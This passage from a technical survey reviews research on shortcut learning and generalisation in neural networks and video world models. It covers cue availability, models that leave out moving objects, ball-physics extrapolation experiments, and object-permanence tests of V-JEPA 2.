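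Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a particular artificial dataset. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a "feature". They define the term and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

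By this measure, elapsed time is about as simple as a cue can be, since the rule "gone from frame 6 on" is one threshold on one number. To tell whether the key is in the lock, a network has to find two small shapes, which may be almost anywhere in the grid, and compare their positions.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability depends, for example, on how strong the cue is and how many times it appears in the input. They generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right less often but was more available. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

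The networks relied more on the less predictive cue when it was sufficiently more available than the other cue. This happened, for example, when a shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input as the more predictive cue. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more, and networks with only linear layers showed much less of this bias.

A theorem in the same work gives the trade-off for a wide two-layer network with a common nonlinearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero). Let $a_i$ be the availability of cue $i$ and let $\mu_i$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

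$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2.$$

Cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time have $\mu \approx 1.04$ and $\mu \approx 1.28$. The worse cue therefore has more influence once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the better one. The proof uses several approximations, so 1.24 is only a rough guide to what a real network would do.

The size of a feature also affects how much a classifier relies on it. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated an image's category, a classifier over-relied on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. A bird classifier made fewer mistakes on birds in front of unusual backgrounds when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background in its images.

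Both findings make it plausible that a model trained on the wall videos would learn to rely on elapsed time rather than the key. The key fills only 1% of the picture, while the Transformer receives the frame number with every patch of every frame. But no one has measured how available either cue is to that model.

These experiments also used classifiers, whereas a frame predictor has to draw the key. Drawing the key could make it easier to use as a cue, but Hein and Diepold's video transformer still removed the wall too early.

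Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when its correlation with the true label rose. The measure also failed when the data contained several shortcuts, because it could not detect one that the network learned later than the others. A developer who found and removed the clock could therefore still miss a slower shortcut, such as one based on picking up the key.

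### Encodings that leave out the moving object

Models that predict encodings can fail more drastically, because the encoding may not contain the event at all. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) showed this with videos of a single dot moving over a noisy background. In some videos the noise changed every frame, while in others it stayed fixed throughout but differed from video to video.

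With fixed noise, a model can reach zero loss without encoding the dot:

1. The encoder copies values of the background noise, $s$, into the encoding. The noise doesn't change, so every frame of a video has the same encoding.
2. The predictor returns its input unchanged, whatever the action. The prediction error is $\|s - s\|^2 = 0$.
3. A model could also get zero prediction error by giving every video the same encoding. The training method, VICReg, therefore adds a penalty if encodings vary too little from video to video, and another if the numbers in the encoding are correlated. Random noise differs between videos and its values are independent, so it avoids both penalties.

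Sobal and colleagues tested whether real networks do this by training on a million sequences of 17 frames, then fitting a linear layer to read the dot's position from the encodings. Every method worked when the background had no noise or the noise changed each frame. With fixed noise, the models that predicted encodings failed, while a model trained to reconstruct the pixels still located the dot unless the noise was very bright. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar drop.

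Sobal and colleagues hypothesise that the model focuses on the background, and this fits both the derivation and the results. They suggest that a model trained on dash-cam videos might similarly encode cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other road users, but they tested only the toy videos.

Elapsed time is as predictable as a fixed background, but VICReg would penalise an encoding of the frame number alone. It compares encodings of different videos at the same time step, where the frame number is always the same, so the penalty for too little variation would apply. The available shortcuts therefore depend heavily on the details of the loss. With pixel prediction, by contrast, a rule based on elapsed time can still fit the pixels. Pixel prediction does penalise a model for leaving out the dot, but the penalty is small if the dot is small.

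### When more varied data help

The worked example suggests varying the timing of the event, but research on robot policies shows that such variation helps only if it doesn't introduce a new regularity. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines policies trained on collections of many smaller datasets. Each dataset tends to have its own camera angles and tasks, so a policy can use the camera angle to guess the task and ignore the instruction.

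They analyse two datasets of equal weight that share neither tasks $u$ nor camera angles $v$, where task and angle are independent within each dataset. The normalised mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of tasks and angles within the two datasets, a measure of their variety. With one task and one angle per dataset, $C = 0$ and the angle reveals the task completely. With two equally likely tasks and two equally likely angles in each, $C = 4$ bits and the value falls to 0.5.

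The fall is partly due to the normalisation. The angle still shows with certainty which dataset a video comes from, and so which half of the tasks is possible. Variety within each dataset only makes this information a smaller share of the total. Overlap between the datasets removes it, and a second result by Xing and colleagues gives an upper bound on the mutual information that falls as the overlap grows.

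A test on a real robot arm is consistent with this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a large policy called π0 on two datasets, each with its own camera angle and target object, and then tested it with each camera angle paired with the other dataset's object.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use (0 is none) | Success rate on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
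| Plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helped even though the new data did not include the combinations in the test. But in a simulated experiment, increasing the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 made the problem worse. Each task got its own angle, so the angle now identified the task exactly, and one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

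The wall videos could have the same problem. If a developer varies the timing by placing the key at different distances from the agent, a network could learn to estimate the length of the trip from the first frame and count down to the fade. It would do well on held-out videos with varied timing but fail if an agent stopped on the way. Random pauses would be a better way to vary the timing because they can't be predicted from the first frame. These are extrapolations, since Xing and colleagues studied policies that output actions, not models that predict frames.

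### One recorded action per situation

In world models, a related problem arises when the data show only one action in each situation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a model can fit such data without using the action at all. Their training set consists of situations $x_i$, actions $a_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. Proposition 1 assumes that the situation determines the recorded action, so that $a_i = \pi(x_i)$ for some function $\pi$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$, one can then define a predictor that looks only at the situation:

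$$h_f(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

On every recorded example, $h_f(x_i) = f(x_i, a_i)$. The two predictors give the same outputs and therefore have the same training loss.

For example, suppose every recording in which a cup stands between the gripper's fingers shows the robot closing the gripper and lifting the cup. The rule "cup between the fingers means success" fits these recordings perfectly, but it also predicts success if the robot opens the gripper.

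The proposition has a limited scope:

- **The data contain one action per situation.** If a policy acts partly at random, the same situation can appear with different actions, and the assumption may fail.
- **The predictor can be any function of the situation.** A real network is more restricted. It shares parameters across situations, so it may learn from a similar scene what opening the gripper does.
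- **The outcome is a single success or failure, scored with a logistic loss.** The robot models that Xu, Hu and colleagues tested train on other objectives. The proof itself needs only the equality of the outputs, so the argument carries over to other losses that compare a prediction with a recorded outcome.

Xu, Hu and colleagues also stress that the result shows only that ignoring the action is possible, not that a trained network does so.

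The background training videos for the wall task nearly meet the main assumption, because the agent always uses the key. A rule that ignores what the agent does with the key can fit these videos if it gets the timing right.

Proposition 2 describes data that would penalise such a rule. Suppose the training set contains pairs with the same situation but different actions, one of which succeeds and one of which fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to assign the same probability of success $p$ to both. Its loss on the pair is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A predictor that uses the action can do better. If its scores for the two actions (the log-odds of success) differ by $\Delta$, its loss on the pair can be as low as

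$$2\log(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}),$$

which is about 0.25 for $\Delta = 4$ and approaches 0 as $\Delta$ grows. Xu, Hu and colleagues used this reasoning to design training data for robot world models.

For the wall, a matching pair would be two videos that are identical up to frame 5. In one, the agent inserts the key at frame 6 and the wall disappears. In the other, the agent keeps the key and the wall stays up. The best clock rule predicts 0.5 at frame 6 and has an error of 0.25 in each video. Averaged over all pixels and frames in the worked example, that error is only 0.00025, so a model trained on pixels would get a weak signal even from ideal pairs.

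## Do video models learn the rule or copy the nearest training example?

Nobody could say for certain which rule the model had learned in the vanishing wall example. Simulated physics makes this easier to work out because researchers know the law behind every video and choose the speeds, sizes and colours in the training videos. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on videos of simulated moving balls. The models predicted motion almost perfectly at familiar speeds but badly at unfamiliar ones, however much data they had. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models mimic the closest training example instead of applying a law of motion, though this explanation is less certain than the errors themselves.

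### Balls with known paths

The simulator produces three kinds of video:

- **Uniform motion.** A ball crosses the picture at constant speed.
- **Collision.** Two balls of different sizes meet head-on and rebound without losing energy.
- **Parabola.** A ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity.

Each video has 32 frames and covers 3.2 seconds in a world 10 units wide. In the training videos, the balls have a radius between 0.7 and 1.5 and a speed between 1 and 4. The tests outside these ranges change the radius (to 0.3 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 2), the speed (to at most 0.8, or 4.5 to 6), or both. All balls have the same density, so a model can infer a ball's mass from its size.

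An autoencoder, pretrained on ordinary images and videos and not trained further, compresses each video. A diffusion model trained from scratch then generates the rest of the video from the first three frames. Three frames are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving, so the input contains the information needed to predict the rest.

A simple program finds the balls in each generated frame and calculates their velocities. The error for a video is

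$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, and $v_t^i$ and $\hat{v}_t^i$ are the generated and true velocities of ball $i$. Even the real videos of uniform motion have an error of 0.010, because the program cannot locate a ball perfectly.

### More data helped only inside the training range

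For uniform motion at familiar speeds and sizes, a model with 22.5 million parameters and 30,000 training videos had an error of 0.022. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error fell to 0.012, close to the minimum. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error at familiar speeds and sizes. The pattern was the same for collisions and falling balls.

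More data did not reliably reduce errors outside the training range. A model with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively. A model with 456 million parameters was no better on the largest set, and training for three times as long made little difference. Like extra wall videos with unchanged timing, extra videos of balls at speeds between 1 and 4 can't penalise a rule that goes wrong at speed 5.

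However, an error of 0.427 is probably smaller than strict copying would produce. A model that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest training speed would be off by an average of 1.25 for the fast balls and 0.6 for the slow ones. If fast and slow balls are equally common, and a third of the tests change only the radius and cause no error, the overall average would still be about 0.62. The predicted speeds therefore seem to have moved only part of the way towards the training range.

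### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. In these videos, a red ball and four other objects, such as bars, jars and sticks, fall and knock into each other. The four are of different types, chosen from eight, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. Ten templates never appeared in training. Ten people watched the generated videos and judged by first impression whether each one obeyed the laws of physics.

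| Parameters | Templates in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar templates | Abnormal videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The set of 6 templates already includes every pair of object types, so the model had been trained on interactions between any two types. Yet two thirds of its videos of new combinations looked wrong. Training on more combinations helped a great deal, and so did using a larger model.

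Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the variety of combinations instead of just the number of videos. That is plausible, since extra videos alone did not help with the unfamiliar speeds. But each template added 100,000 videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more videos. The judges also didn't check whether a video matched the simulator, so they would have counted a plausible but wrong outcome as normal.

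In simpler scenes, the models could combine whole events. One model was trained on videos in which either a blue square moved or a red ball bounced off a wall, but never both, and it correctly predicted the two movements together. Another combined a collision and a bounce that it had seen only in separate videos. When the bounce videos contained no red ball, though, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues think the model was drawing on those bounce videos. Like the explanation for the wall's early fade, this is an interpretation of predicted frames.

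### Speeds missing from the middle of the range

A more revealing experiment removed speeds from the middle of the training range. In the most extreme version, training balls moved at speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the first three frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of those two ranges. Nothing in the scene pushes or brakes the ball, so its speed should stay the same.

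When the gap was narrower, the model predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. Putting some of the missing speeds back also helped, even though the total stayed at 200,000 videos. In this experiment, the spacing of the training speeds mattered independently of the amount of data.

In the collision version, each ball had its own starting speed. Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of speed combinations from the training set. Errors stayed small for combinations between training cases and became large beyond the outermost ones. A model that could only replay its nearest training video would have made larger errors inside the missing blocks. These models could evidently interpolate, at least across moderate gaps.

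### A ball that turns around

In another test, the training balls moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4 and the test balls at speeds between 1 and 2.5. A model trained only on balls moving to the right made the slow balls too fast but kept their direction. A second model, also trained on mirrored videos with balls moving to the left, occasionally made a slow ball reverse direction after the first three frames.

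Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated a mirrored video as the closest match, but it isn't the closest by any simple measure of motion. A ball at speed 1 moves about 1.3 pixels to the right per frame. The slowest training balls move 3.2 pixels per frame, so its motion differs by 1.9 pixels from a training ball moving right and by 4.5 pixels from one moving left. A strict nearest-example rule would therefore never reverse the ball. The result shows that the mirrored videos influenced the prediction, but the model may have generated one of several familiar motions because the slow input didn't clearly match any of them.

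### Colour, size, velocity, shape

Kang and colleagues tested which features matter most when a model relates a new scene to its training videos. They paired features in training and broke the pairing in the test. For example, all balls in the training videos were red and all squares were blue. They then tested the model on a blue ball or a red square moving at constant speed. A correct prediction keeps both the object's colour and its shape.

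Instead, the blue ball turned into a square right after the first three frames, and the red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. The other pairs gave the following results:

| Features paired in training | Prediction when the test breaks the pairing |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour stays, shape changes |
| Size and shape | Size stays, shape changes |
| Velocity and shape | Velocity stays, shape changes |
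| Colour and size | Colour stays, size changes |
| Colour and velocity | Colour stays, velocity changes |
| Size and velocity | Size stays, velocity changes |

This gives the order colour > size > velocity > shape. In control runs where every ball was red, the predicted sizes and speeds stayed correct even in extreme cases. The changes therefore came from the conflict between features, not from a general tendency to distort objects.

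The order is not always strict. When training used only two sizes, one for each colour, the size changed in all 202 test cases, but it shifted only slightly when training used a continuous range of sizes. Size and velocity also combined well over most of the range, and the preference for size appeared mainly at the extremes.

Kang and colleagues propose that a model keeps the feature that would take the most pixels to change. A square that just encloses a ball differs from it only at the corners, which make up about 21% of the square, whereas changing the object's colour changes every pixel in it. They tested this by replacing the square with a ring. Turning a ring into a ball means erasing its outer part and filling its hole, which changes many more pixels. The model then no longer always kept the colour, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

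That result supports the pixel explanation, although Kang and colleagues did not measure the distances between the images or their encodings. It also suggests that the order depends on the values chosen. Two similar shades of red would probably be a weaker cue than red and blue. Availability similarly affected which cue a classifier used in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

### Is it really retrieval?

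"Retrieval" is a metaphor, because the network has no library of videos to search. Kang and colleagues do not report comparing its outputs with individual training videos. The metaphor fits the changes of shape and the drift towards familiar speeds, but it fits less well with the accurate predictions inside the missing blocks or the combinations of separate events. A network could produce most of these results by fitting a smooth function to its training data and drifting towards familiar values elsewhere.

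Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, turned the competing explanations into formulas. Let $\theta$ be the value that a video should show, such as the strength of gravity, and $\hat{\theta}$ the value measured in the generated video. If a model copies the nearest familiar case, $\hat{\theta}$ should stop at the edge of the familiar range when $\theta$ goes beyond it. If it falls back on a single default $\theta_0$, such as Earth's gravity, then

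$$\hat{\theta} = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far the model follows the request.

Neither formula fitted two of the three pretrained generators tested. When the motion was clear enough to measure, the video usually followed a consistent law with a wrong value, which depended on the random seed. One seed might give weak gravity for every request, and another strong gravity. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because the average could look like a single default value that no individual video has.

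The gravity test doesn't refute the explanation of Kang and colleagues. It gave the request as text, such as a mention of the Moon, whereas the ball models only had to continue a motion they could see. Its simple drawn scenes were also very different from the generators' usual training videos. But the result is a good reason to repeat the ball tests with many seeds per scene. If the same slow ball reverses with one seed and continues with another, copying the nearest example cannot be the whole explanation.

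A wrong video also doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant information. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that researchers could read a signal of physical plausibility from the internal activations of video diffusion models even when the models generated videos that broke the same physical laws. Hein and Diepold's network similarly encoded the key's position but mispredicted the wall.

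### Could the encoder, the model size or the narrow data be to blame?

The autoencoder discards little information about velocity. When Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded the real videos of uniform motion, the velocity error rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. The order of cues also stayed the same with the autoencoder from another video model, CogVideo. However, these checks don't rule out that the autoencoder represents velocity in a form that makes extrapolation hard.

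Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, tested this more directly by changing how the model predicts. Their model works on the same kinds of simulated scenes:

1. It turns the first three frames into encodings that record where features are in the picture.
2. The differences between successive encodings serve as velocities, and the difference between the velocities serves as an acceleration.
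3. A small network predicts only how the acceleration changes. Fixed arithmetic then updates the velocity and the position.

For example, a ball at speed 6 might have positions 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 in the first three frames. Its velocity is 0.6 per frame and its acceleration is 0, so the next position is 3.8. The same arithmetic works at speeds that never appeared in training. A falling ball has constant acceleration, so again the network has almost nothing to learn. Collisions are a harder test because the velocity changes suddenly.

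The table shows the average position errors over five tasks, with a separate model for each task.

| Model | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| Built-in arithmetic with the standard autoencoder | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Built-in arithmetic with position encodings | 0.044 | 0.057 |

The full model also did better on collisions, with an error after impact of 0.104 outside the range, compared with 0.333 for the diffusion model. The middle row suggests that the standard autoencoder isn't the main obstacle, though better encodings clearly help. But these figures are for images of 256 × 256 pixels. At 128 × 128, the resolution that Kang and colleagues used for the balls, one model that learned all five tasks with the standard autoencoder had an error of 0.273 outside the range, worse than the diffusion model's 0.222. Li, Liu and colleagues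 ran each setting only once, so the role of the encoder is still partly uncertain.

Their full model has 4.1 million parameters and the diffusion baseline 106 million, so a lack of parameters can't explain the baseline's errors on these tasks. The full model succeeds largely because its designers built in the form of the law. Other work also suggests that added structure helps. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports better predictions at unfamiliar speeds than the standard diffusion models after training on only 10 or 100 videos. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) describes a differently structured model that tracked balls of unfamiliar size and speed, but shows this on only four sequences. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) instead gave a standard generator extra training with rewards for Newtonian motion. This reduced one measure of position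 error by about 7% on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than in training.

Misreading the speed of a fast ball from the frames is unlikely to be the main cause of the models' errors. When Kang and colleagues also gave a collision model the starting state as numbers, its errors outside the training range became slightly larger. A text description made them much larger. However, the numbers were themselves outside the range that the network had learned to use.

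The narrow training set is harder to rule out as a cause. Training only on balls with speeds between 1 and 4 does little to teach a network that speed can take any value. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a generator with broad pretraining, on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside, higher than the 0.014 and 0.358 of a model trained from scratch. They attribute this to the large difference between internet videos and plain simulated balls.

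### Pendulums that follow the law

A later experiment with pretrained generators had much better results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement, the pendulum's length and the starting image, and were trained with the usual generative loss. Before fine-tuning, none of them produced a normal swing.

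The best model, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 mm on unseen cases, less than the width of one pixel. Li, Wang and colleagues also halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, which never happened in training. Wan followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, a result that replaying a training video would not produce.

The most demanding test used the fact that a real pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing. Its period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°, but the usual small-angle approximation gives the same period for both. The part of the motion that shows this effect made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. Given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models matched the longer period more closely than the approximation does.

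From a single still image at 60°, only Wan did so, with three of four seeds. Another model, Hunyuan, left the lamp frozen in the air, although it continued a swing correctly when its input already showed one. A model can therefore handle a motion well and still fail because it infers the wrong starting state.

The pendulum tests went less far beyond the training data than the ball tests. The pendulum lengths ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 m, compared with 0.81 to 1.51 m in training, while some balls moved 50% faster than any in the training videos. The pendulum generators' pretraining data may also have included swinging objects, but Stable Video Diffusion had broad pretraining too and still did badly with the balls. The two experiments differ in the generators, inputs, fine-tuning method and distance between training and test, and no one has varied these one at a time to find out which caused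 the different results.

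## Do models trained on large collections of natural video make similar errors?

Models trained on natural video also fail in simple scenes, for example when a ball rolls out of sight. However, researchers have traced few of these failures to a regularity in the training videos, and some may come from how the models are tested. Most of the evidence concerns V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2, which predict encodings instead of pixels.

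### High scores in simple scenes, low scores in realistic ones

Early results were encouraging. Garrido and colleagues tested a V-JEPA model trained on about two million videos of sports, cooking lessons and other activities. They gave it violation-of-expectation pairs from three benchmarks without further training. Its prediction error was larger on the impossible video in 98% of the pairs from IntPhys, the benchmark by Riochet and colleagues, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did only marginally better than untrained networks.

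These are best-case scores. The error depends on how many earlier frames a model receives, and Garrido and colleagues chose the number that gave each model its highest score on each physical property. They did the same for the competing models, so the comparison is fair, but the models would probably score lower with a single fixed number of frames.

The results also varied by property. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98.1% on GRASP videos about whether objects have support, but it did not clearly beat untrained networks on videos about collisions, solid obstacles or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate may be too low to capture collisions, or that collisions may be too rare in the training videos. Gandhi and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the key-and-lock task.

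*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,416 videos, each about 10 seconds long. The scenes look realistic, the camera often moves, and in every test something blocks the view of an object.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
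| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Humans | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' scores on the main set are again the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. People also had a harder task than the models, because they rated one video at a time. When Bordes and colleagues scored the models on single videos, their scores were even closer to chance.

Bordes and colleagues name memory as one likely reason for the drop, since objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. But its scenes are also more complex, so the scores alone can't show whether a model lost track of a hidden object or misinterpreted something else in the scene. Camera movement doesn't fully explain the drop, because the models were also close to chance when the camera was still.

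### Reading a hidden ball from a prediction

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, removed the complex scenery and looked directly at what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden part of the picture. Their test has four steps:

1. They render a ball that moves at constant speed in front of a textured background. At a chosen moment, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions are identical outside the strip along which the ball travels.
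2. The encoder receives four frames, about half a second, in which the ball is visible. From then on, the strip is missing from its input, but the rest of the picture remains.
3. The predictor fills in the encoding of the missing strip.
4. The encoder also processes both complete versions. The ball counts as present if the prediction is closer to the encoding of the version with the ball.

This is a violation-of-expectation test that uses only the hidden region, so differences elsewhere in the picture can't affect the result. Each measurement covers two frames, or 0.27 seconds, across 60 scenes that vary in ball size and number of moving distractors.

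A prediction could be closer to one version for reasons unrelated to the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with scenes that never contained a ball. A model that retains no information about the ball should score the same on both tests, and that score need not be 50%. The table gives the share of scenes counted as "ball present" for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes.

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
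|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| No ball drawn, moving version | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| No ball drawn, stationary version | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The moving ball disappeared from ViT-H's prediction within 0.3 seconds, and just as quickly from those of the smaller ViT-L and the larger ViT-g. Larger balls did not remain in the prediction longer. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H's prediction contained the moving ball in only 1% to 3% of scenes for every ball size.

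The models did somewhat better with a ball that had stopped before it disappeared. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H averaged 41%, ViT-L 16% and ViT-g 13%. Copying the last encoding made while the ball was visible would have scored 97% to 98%.

In another version, an opaque box closes over the ball, stays in place or moves, and later opens. ViT-H's prediction contained the ball in 5% of scenes when a moving box opened after half a second, and in none when it opened after two seconds. With a stationary box, the share never exceeded 17%. It was at most 7% in both controls, one with a box that had never held a ball and the other with a ball that left the picture just as the box closed.

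These percentages hide a weak trace of the ball. Xie and Alanwar also measured where the prediction $\hat{z}$ lies between the encoding without the ball, $z_a$, and the encoding with it, $z_p$:

$$\alpha = \frac{(\hat{z} - z_a)\cdot(z_p - z_a)}{\|z_p - z_a\|^2}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to no ball and an $\alpha$ of 1 to a ball. For the moving ball, ViT-H's $\alpha$ was 0.43 after 0.53 seconds and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 when there had never been a ball. The predictor therefore retained some information about the ball, but not enough to bring its prediction closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it.

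### Why does the ball disappear?

Limited memory is a poor explanation for these errors. V-JEPA models process only a few seconds of video at a time, but the frames showing the ball were in the same clip as the hidden strip. A linear classifier could also tell from the encoder's output whether a closed box held a ball, with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. When Xie and Alanwar applied a classifier trained on the encoder's output to the predictor's output, it found the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so these results do not show that it could carry the information from one clip to the next.

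**An unfamiliar query** explains part of the failure. In training, V-JEPA 2's masks hide the same blocks in every frame and cover about 90% of the picture. The main test hides one strip, and only after the ball has been visible there. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried hiding a block from the start, so that the ball rolled into it. If the ball had been visible for 2.1 seconds beforehand, ViT-H's prediction now contained it in 52% of scenes 0.27 seconds after it entered the block. But when the rest of the picture stayed visible, the ball disappeared from all three models' predictions within 0.8 seconds.

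When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in training, ViT-H's share stayed between 87% and 100% for 1.1 seconds and then fell to 27%. ViT-L and ViT-g didn't benefit, with shares of 12% and 18% at 0.27 seconds. The query therefore strongly affects ViT-H's results, and no one has explained why the other two models differ.

**A strategy learned in training** is the explanation closest to a shortcut. When a training mask hides a block, some of the surrounding picture is still visible at the same instant. A predictor could learn to fill the block from its surroundings instead of from earlier frames, which would usually produce background. ViT-H did better when most of the surroundings were hidden, which fits this explanation. A test in which the ball became visible again at the end of the clip also fits, because the prediction changed only in the time step right before the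 ball reappeared, where the share rose from 0% to 15%.

Xie and Alanwar present this as a hypothesis, and one of their results counts against it. When they trained ViT-L further on natural video with the same kind of mask, its prediction contained the moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The masks alone therefore don't force a model to ignore the past. The further training differed from the original in other ways, such as clip length and the share of the picture that the masks covered, and no experiment has separated these factors.

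So it would be premature to attribute the missing ball to a shortcut. Researchers would first need to show that filling a block from its surroundings gives low error on the original training videos, and that V-JEPA 2 relies on this rule.

Training influences what a model predicts for hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-H's predictor on natural video with a mixture of masks, half of which hid a block from a random moment until the end of the clip. After this training, the prediction contained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but often in the wrong place. After 0.8 seconds, the prediction was closest in 77% of scenes to a version in which the ball had stopped where it was last seen, so the model had apparently learned to predict that hidden objects stay still.

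### The coin in the closed hand

Xie and Alanwar do use the word "shortcut" for a different experiment. They took videos of a real hand that opens, closes and opens again, and added an artificial coin to the open palm. The model had to predict what the hand would contain when it reopened.

The training videos came in two versions: either the coin lay on the palm and was still there at the end, or there was never a coin. A model can get both right with the rule "a hand that held a coin will reveal a coin", regardless of whether the coin was there when the hand closed. In a third version, the coin disappears from the palm 0.8 seconds before the hand closes, so a model using this rule would wrongly predict a coin.

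| What the model trained on | Coin stays in the hand | Coin removed before closing | No coin at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions, predictor only | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Two versions, encoder and predictor | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All three versions, encoder and predictor | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| All three versions plus synthetic boxes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model predicted a coin. After training on two versions, it predicted a coin in every case where the coin was already gone. Training the encoder as well did not help with these cases, but adding the third version did, because it broke the link between cue and outcome, as the contrasting pairs of Xu, Hu and colleagues did.

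This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the early fade of the green wall, since the designers knew which cue and outcome went together in training and then separated them. But the table covers only eight hand movements, just three of which had a version with the coin removed, so the 33% is a single case.

### Models that keep track of hidden objects

VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, shows the same failure as V-JEPA 2. In similar tests by Xie and Alanwar, it reconstructed even the largest hidden ball for only 0.3 seconds.

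Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts the next piece of a compressed video, did better when the hidden object stayed in place. Xie and Alanwar compared the probability it assigned to a ball in the opened box with the probability it assigned to a control in which the ball had left the picture. When the box was stationary, the ball was more probable than the control in 97% of scenes after about one second and in 87% after about two. When the box moved, the ball was more probable in only 53% and 23% of scenes. Cosmos seems to predict that a hidden object will be where it was last visible, much like the V-JEPA 2 predictor after its training on natural video. However, Xie and Alanwar ran Cosmos below its usual resolution and have no explanation for why the ball in the moving box became less probable than the control.

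An older and much more specialised model, Loci-Looped (2023), did keep track of hidden objects. It reserves a separate slot in its internal state for each object, so it can retain the object's properties while the object is out of view. Xie and Alanwar count it among the models built with or trained specifically for object permanence. Its success depends on structure that a general predictor lacks, as was the case with the built-in arithmetic that helped with unfamiliar ball speeds.

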